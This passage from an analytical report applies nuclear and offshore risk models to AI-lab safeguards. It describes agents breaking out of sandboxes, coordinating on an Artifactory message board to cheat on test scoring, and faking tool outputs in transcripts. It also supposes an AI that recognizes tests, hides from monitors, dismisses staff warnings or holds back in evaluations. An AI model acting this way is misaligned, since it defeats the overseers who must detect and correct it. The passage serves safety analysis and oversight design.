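| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of Artifactory credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day |

The staff who investigated the June alert already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Two groups at OpenAI had therefore seen the board before July, but the leaders in charge of the outage response did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. Warning signs at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had also appeared in several places without anyone connecting them.

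In a risk model, this would count against communication between teams. The decision of 27 June is harder to assign to a factor because OpenAI has not published the reason for it. The on-call staff may have lacked the authority to stop a test, felt pressure to finish it or not understood the danger. Each explanation corresponds to a different node in the model and would need a different remedy. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

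Independent evidence covers only part of this. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board from 7 to 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common motive was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

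By agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not assess how well its safeguards worked or how well it had investigated the incident. The account of supervision and response above therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Its embarrassing details make it more credible, but OpenAI chose which details to include.

The incident is the strongest public evidence about how a lab's safeguards work under attack, but we can't calculate a failure rate from it or conclude that OpenAI is worse than its competitors. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). A lab that keeps poor logs and doesn't investigate would have fewer incidents to report. In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent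 AI incidents. OpenAI's unused monitors may be an example of such methods.

### Counts that labs could publish

Nuclear plants record demands (occasions on which a piece of equipment has to work) as well as failures. Analysts can therefore use the industry's failure rate for valves both as the probability of a basic event and as a standard for judging individual plants.

AI developers have begun to publish failures, but not the number of demands (occasions on which a system could have failed). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* is a running record of cases in which its models affected outsiders. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Without the number of demands, incident counts can't be used to compare failure rates. For example,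 if one lab reports ten sandbox escapes among a million agents and another reports five among 100,000, the second lab's failure rate is five times as high.

Labs could publish the following counts:

| Practice | Failures | Demands | How a lab could improve the figure without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents that reach a forbidden network | Agents told to try to escape | Use a weak model or stop the attempts early |
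| Monitoring coverage | Agent runs without a working monitor | All runs, including training and internal tests | Leave research runs out of the total |
| Monitoring accuracy | Planted violations that the monitor misses | All planted violations | Plant only obvious ones |
| Response to alerts | Severe alerts that staff neither rule out nor act on within 30 minutes | All severe alerts | Classify fewer alerts as severe |
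| Staff concerns | Concerns without a written answer within 30 days | All concerns raised | Discourage staff from raising them |
| Release decisions | Models in use before the required tests are complete | All models released or used internally | Require fewer tests |
| Repairs | Safety fixes that miss their deadline | All fixes due | Set later deadlines |

An outside evaluator with access to the records could set the definitions and check a sample of cases, which would make most of these tricks harder. Competitors would learn almost nothing from the figures about how to build a better model, so a lab would have less reason to withhold them than to withhold the evidence Anthropic redacted. But a lab might reasonably delay publishing a high failure rate for isolation until it had fixed the weakness.

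Several of these counts would grow quickly. Nuclear operators regularly test standby pumps because real emergencies are too rare to provide enough data. A lab can similarly test a monitor by planting thousands of violations. Comparing how staff at different labs respond to alerts might not require many cases. If staff at one lab mishandled 2 of 40 severe alerts and staff at another mishandled 12 of 40, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

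Failures of isolation are harder to count because agents can share what they learn. Hundreds of agents used the same method to get data from Hugging Face within hours of its discovery. A lab could record this as hundreds of failures or as one. Both figures are useful, since the first shows how far the failure spread and the second is a better guide to how often new weaknesses appear. Agents may also falsify the records. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts that Greenblatt and his colleagues examined, agents had made a tool appear to return something other than its real output. The cases they saw were trials that were easy to notice, and the agents did not manage to alter the original transcripts.

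The counts would also go out of date faster than counts for valves. A sandbox that contained last year's model a thousand times may not contain a stronger one, so labs would need to report isolation and monitoring counts separately for each model and repeat the tests before using a new model. Counts of how people respond to alerts or complete repairs should stay valid longer because they depend less on what the models can do.

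Even with good counts, the small number of labs would limit comparisons between them. The nuclear survey covered 63 sites, enough for a correlation of about 0.25 to be statistically significant. With the twelve companies that SaferAI scored, a correlation between a practice and later incidents would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant. A large lab could learn more by comparing its own teams, as an oil company can compare its platforms. It could check whether teams that respond slowly to alerts later have more escapes.

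## A trial model of an AI lab, and the objections to it

An analyst could apply the offshore models to an AI developer with little change. All figures in the following illustration are invented. A lab has trained a dangerous AI model, which is released and stays in use only if three safeguards fail: testing before release misses the danger, monitoring during use misses it too, and staff warnings don't reach anyone who could withdraw the model.

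An auditor gives the lab's management a single grade from A to F, and the analyst converts it into a failure probability for each safeguard with the Risk_OMT curve:

q = q_L × (q_H ÷ q_L)^r.

As before, q_L and q_H are a safeguard's failure probabilities under the best and worst practice. The lab gets a D, so r is 7/12. If experts put q_L at 0.01 and q_H at 0.5, each safeguard fails with probability 0.01 × 50^(7/12) = 0.098. All three fail with probability 0.098³ = 0.00094, so about one dangerous model in 1,060 gets through.

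Other experts might think that safeguards fail only one time in ten even at the worst lab, and put q_H at 0.1. The joint probability is then 0.000056, about 17 times lower for the same lab and audit.

| | q_H = 0.5 | q_H = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard fails, grade D | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| All three fail, grade D | 0.00094 | 0.000056 |
| All three fail, grade B | 0.000019 | 0.0000056 |
| Reduction in risk from D to B | 50-fold | 10-fold |

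These figures hold only if the grade is exactly right. If C, D and E are equally likely to be the right grade, the joint probability with q_H at 0.5 is 0.0026, nearly three times as high, because an E would add far more risk than a C would remove.

### What the experts decide before the audit

The reduction from D to B is exactly q_H ÷ q_L, so the experts chose its size when they set the limits, before anyone visited the lab. They also chose its direction, because the curve makes better grades safer whenever q_H is larger than q_L. An analyst who reports that better management would cut the risk 50-fold is repeating their assumption. In the simulator studies of reactor crews, analysts' estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten, so a disagreement between 0.1 and 0.5 would not be unusual.

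*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to make such models useful. It suggests that two models can give very different totals and still rank the same measures as reducing risk most, and it counts this agreement as a good sign. That is reasonable if the models reach their rankings in different ways, but any two models that use this curve will imply that management matters, even if it doesn't.

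The limits also determine how the safeguards rank. Suppose the lab can raise the management of only one safeguard from D to B. The risk falls by a factor of 3.7 if that safeguard's limits are 50-fold apart, and by 2.2 if they are 10-fold apart. The safeguard with the widest limits therefore ranks first, but the experts may have set those limits wide only because they knew little about that safeguard.

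### Can culture be a node?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object to treating safety culture as a component that an organization can install with a predictable effect on risk. In their view, culture affects which actions people consider possible and legitimate, but does not by itself produce those actions. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether this prevents an accident depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept the cost of stopping.

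They give a similar warning about official critics, whom some organizations appoint to question safety claims. In experiments, an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group saw the dissent as a formality. An auditor who only checks whether a lab has an official critic would give the lab the same mark whether that critic can delay a release or is ignored by everybody.

The trial model can't represent interactions between organizational conditions. Suppose that warnings fail to stop a dangerous model half the time when staff are afraid to speak and nobody independent can halt a release. Fixing either problem alone lowers this to 40 per cent, but fixing both lowers it to 5 per cent. If the two conditions were separate factors in the Risk_OMT curve, fixing each would multiply the failure probability by 0.8, so the model would give 32 per cent for fixing both. A conditional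 probability table can give the correct figure for each of the four combinations of conditions, if those figures are known.

The objection is therefore convincing against a single node called "culture" or "management", especially if a lab wants to know what to change. It is weaker against narrow nodes with a table that allows them to interact. A general score can still help predict where failures are more likely, as climate surveys did for leaks on oil platforms, but it doesn't show a lab which changes would move it from D to B.

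### Following every procedure and still drifting

Even a lab that follows all its safety procedures may become less safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for how an organization comes to accept a practice that breaks its own safety norms because nothing bad happens when it breaks them. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are prone to this.

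Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had openly recorded damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next approval easier. By the night before the launch, those who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, whereas previously someone had to show that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues see a similar sequence at Boeing, where a minor piece of flight software for the 737 MAX gained more authority over the aircraft in steps and came to rely on a single sensor. Assessors judged each change acceptable. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and the other in 2019.

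They identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organizational divisions that keep information from people who need it, and oversight that loses its independence. Reviews and sign-offs don't stop these mechanisms, because the people reviewing and signing off apply the standard that has already slipped.

The standard used in an audit can fall in the same way, because a C in Risk_OMT means average practice in the industry. If all AI labs cut their testing time by half, each could keep its C while its safeguards became worse. Grades based on fixed measures, such as the share of models that staff put into use before finishing the required tests, would reveal the change.

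The trial model also shows why past success is weak evidence. Suppose the lab is equally likely to deserve a D or an E, with q_H at 0.5. If it stops twenty dangerous models in a row, the probability that it deserves an E falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. Testing single safeguards with planted problems is much more informative. In sixty such tests, a lab that deserves a D would fail about 6, compared with about 11 for a lab that deserves an E.

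Whether AI labs are drifting is an open question. Barkett and colleagues admit that weaker safety policies and the departures of safety researchers are consistent with both drift and learning under difficult conditions. They propose a test using the policies' revision histories, in which changes should follow new safety findings if companies are learning and competitors' moves if they are drifting. The test would be easy to run because the documents are public. It would still not give an analyst the probability that drift ends in disaster, and their three cases can't provide one either, because all three ended in disaster.

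In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe how drift could affect several safeguards at once. They analysed a generic lab whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The lab's policies determine what the agent may do, how closely people review its code and what triggers an alarm. Over time, exceptions to the permissions accumulate, staff delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers get more code to check but no more time. Each change is sensible by itself, but all of them weaken control. The researchers worked from public documents and have not confirmed that this happens at any real lab.

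If they are right, that supports the trial model's main structural assumption, that one organizational condition affects all the safeguards together. It also shows that infrequent audits are risky, because with q_H at 0.5, a drop of one grade makes the failure of all three safeguards seven times as likely.

### Tables that go out of date

A lab can also change suddenly. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a lab replaces an AI model with a more capable one, its monitoring is still set up for the old model. The management grade stays the same because nobody has neglected anything, but the probability that monitoring fails may be very different.

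The analyst can allow for this by separating the probabilities that depend on the AI model from those that depend on people. When a new model arrives, the analyst could reset the failure probability for monitoring to its upper limit until staff have tested the monitor on that model. In the example, this would raise it from 0.098 to 0.5 and increase the joint probability fivefold, to 0.0048. The probability for escalation could stay unchanged, because the same people still handle the warnings.

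Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop broadly favoured this kind of update after events such as a much more capable release or a new kind of attack, as well as on a regular schedule. But they doubted that the people who build risk models and test AI systems have the resources to keep up. If a lab releases a model every two months but needs three months to revise its tables, the tables it uses will always be out of date.

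### Changing the model instead of the lab

Once a score affects whether a company may release a product, the company has a reason to improve the score by any means. Kroll and colleagues cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department changed core assumptions in its risk model after a stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that led to its collapse.

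The trial model is very vulnerable to this. A lab that persuades the experts to lower q_H from 0.5 to 0.1 improves its result 17-fold, whereas raising its management from D to C improves it only sevenfold. The limits therefore need at least as much protection from the lab's influence as the audit does. A regulator could have independent experts set them before any audit and use the same limits for every lab. Jackson and colleagues' participants also wanted to bar organizations from auditing developers they provide services to.

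These measures would make cheating harder, but an honest group of experts could still set a wrong limit, such as 0.1 when the true value is 0.5.

### An AI that defeats several safeguards

Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations often multiply low failure probabilities, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. The trial model makes this mistake easy, because it includes only one common cause of failure. A capable AI could be another. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents got past several safeguards through one shared software service.

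Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a dangerous model can recognize tests, hide its actions from the monitor and convince staff that their warnings are false alarms, however good the management is. The probability that it gets through is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00094 = 0.011.

Moving from D to B now reduces the risk by about 8 per cent, instead of by a factor of 50. Even if the chance of such a model is one in a thousand, the improvement only cuts the risk by about half. Such a capability is plausible because skills tend to develop together. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI model that is good at writing malware to also be good at evading detection.

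Managers affect this term when they decide how capable an AI model to use before they have safeguards to match, and whether the monitor is a copy of the AI it watches. But an audit of staff, training and procedures won't reveal the size of the term, which in this example matters more than everything the audit does measure. A lab could estimate the term with tests in which an AI actively tries to defeat all the safeguards, although a very capable AI might hold back in the tests.

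### When the staff are AI agents

Human factors usually means people's fatigue, training and teamwork. In AI labs, AI agents now write much of the code and help test and monitor other models, so how a lab organizes its agents may also affect how often safeguards fail.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same AI model. In one task, they had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that catches at least 95 per cent of cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average. No solution could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

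The teams mostly gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

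Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete software less often and so noticed fewer dangers. When they noticed one, they were more likely to explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points.

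That explanation is plausible but less certain than the gap itself. Another AI model judged the agents' behaviour from the transcripts, with access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for every judgement, but it may still have been biased towards finding good behaviour in successful runs. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

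Several obvious remedies did not reliably work, including having agents review each other's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the software, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, and by 32 when the manager also wrote a safety specification. The specification alone added 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they did not test more often.

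Unlike nearly everyone who studies human organizations, Srinivasan and colleagues could choose how to organize each team, keep everything else the same and run most versions about thirty times. Nobody can do that with the management of an oil company. A lab could therefore measure how much a safety lead reduces the number of dangers its own agents miss, instead of asking experts to estimate it.

But the measurements may not carry over from one job to another. An analyst who had seen only the sepsis results would have expected Mythos Preview to do badly in a team on the news task. The scores also measure a choice between conflicting goals, so an analyst could not use them as failure probabilities in a fault tree. A lab would have to repeat the experiment with the testing and monitoring work its agents do, and again with each new AI model.

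Using the same AI for several jobs creates a further dependence. Carlucci and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent writes code, tests and documentation, then works from them on its next task. If the agent has a consistent blind spot, the tests that should expose it may have the same blind spot. Risk_OMT assigns a higher probability to joint errors when the same crew does a job and checks it, and an analyst would need a similar adjustment for copies of one AI model.

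### When people check the AI's work

Many labs count on a person to catch what the AI misses. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews evidence that people check less carefully when helped by an automated system that is usually right. In a large randomized study, accurate AI advice raised the share of correct diagnoses by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice did not significantly help, and accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI.

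If those figures applied to safety reviewers at a lab, AI advice would improve their average accuracy as long as it was sound about four times out of five. But average accuracy is a poor guide, because the human check matters most when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI tester misses 5 per cent of dangerous models and a person working alone misses 20 per cent. If their errors were independent, 1 per cent of dangerous models would get past both. If seeing the AI's clean report led the person to miss 60 per cent of the models the AI had missed, 3 per cent would get past both.

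Carlucci and colleagues expect a similar effect in code review. The agent submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm it instead of judging the code independently. More time would not necessarily help. Stein notes that slow, careful reviews avoid some of the errors people make under pressure, but give reviewers months to get used to trusting the tool.

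Adding reviewers may not help either. In experiments that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. People made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, but having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. Similarly, a single safety lead helped AI teams and shared responsibility did not, although the causes may differ between people and AI agents.

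Most of this evidence comes from medicine and aviation, and Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear regulation, the paper's main subject. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance is justified. That paper offers no new data on the size of this gap.

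A lab can measure the probability that human review fails by slipping deliberate errors into the AI's output and recording the share that reviewers miss, as Stein recommends. A rise in that share over several months would also be an early sign of over-reliance on the AI. For the most important findings, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion before seeing the AI's.

### Safety analysis without probabilities

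Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has long criticized probabilistic methods, sets out the main alternative in *Engineering a Safer World*. She treats an accident as a loss of control. A system is safe as long as it stays within limits called safety constraints, which managers, operators and machines all help to enforce. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that this approach may suit AI because control can fail even when every component behaves as its designers intended.

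System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for applying the idea. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. For each order, they ask how it could be dangerous, for example if it comes too late or never comes. Finally, they look for reasons this might happen.

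Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their generic lab. One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match what the AI can do. One dangerous action is the safety team shutting an agent down only after it has done harm. This could happen because the alert sat in a queue, or because the team noticed the problem at once but needed approval to act. In both cases, the monitoring might count as a success in a fault tree with a box for "monitoring fails".

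They also used a related method to look for gaps in the safety documents that developers publish. The documents named someone who could expand the use of an AI model before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. The documents also described controls on access and permissions without identifying who keeps the rules up to date. The labs may have filled these gaps internally. Still, an auditor could ask a precise question about each gap, which a grade of D would not make possible.

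Findings like these can improve a probabilistic model. Suppose monitoring detects a dangerous model with probability 0.902, as in the example, but 30 per cent of the alerts arrive too late. The safeguard then fails with probability 0.098 + 0.902 × 0.3 = 0.37, nearly four times the original 0.098. An analyst is more likely to find such a delay with STPA than with a list of components, and once found, it is easy to include in the calculation.

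Leveson would not take this last step. She argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that nobody can predict likelihoods accurately for most modern systems, because they differ from earlier systems and past data describe only the past. This is a serious objection to the absolute figures in the trial model, but a weaker one to recent counts from the same lab, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught last month with the current AI model.

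Leaving out probabilities also has a drawback. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their hazards, because they think estimates from public information would give a false impression of precision. They leave the ranking to people inside a lab who have incident histories and monitoring records, and those people would still need to judge which hazards are more likely when deciding what to fix first.

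The method also depends heavily on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues say other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. Their analysis of gradual drift assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately evades its controls.

Touzet and colleagues compared five other industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet whatever the estimates are. For an AI lab, such a requirement might be that one named person can always stop a test. Guarantees about the AI itself are much harder to give, because its developers can't fully explain how it works.
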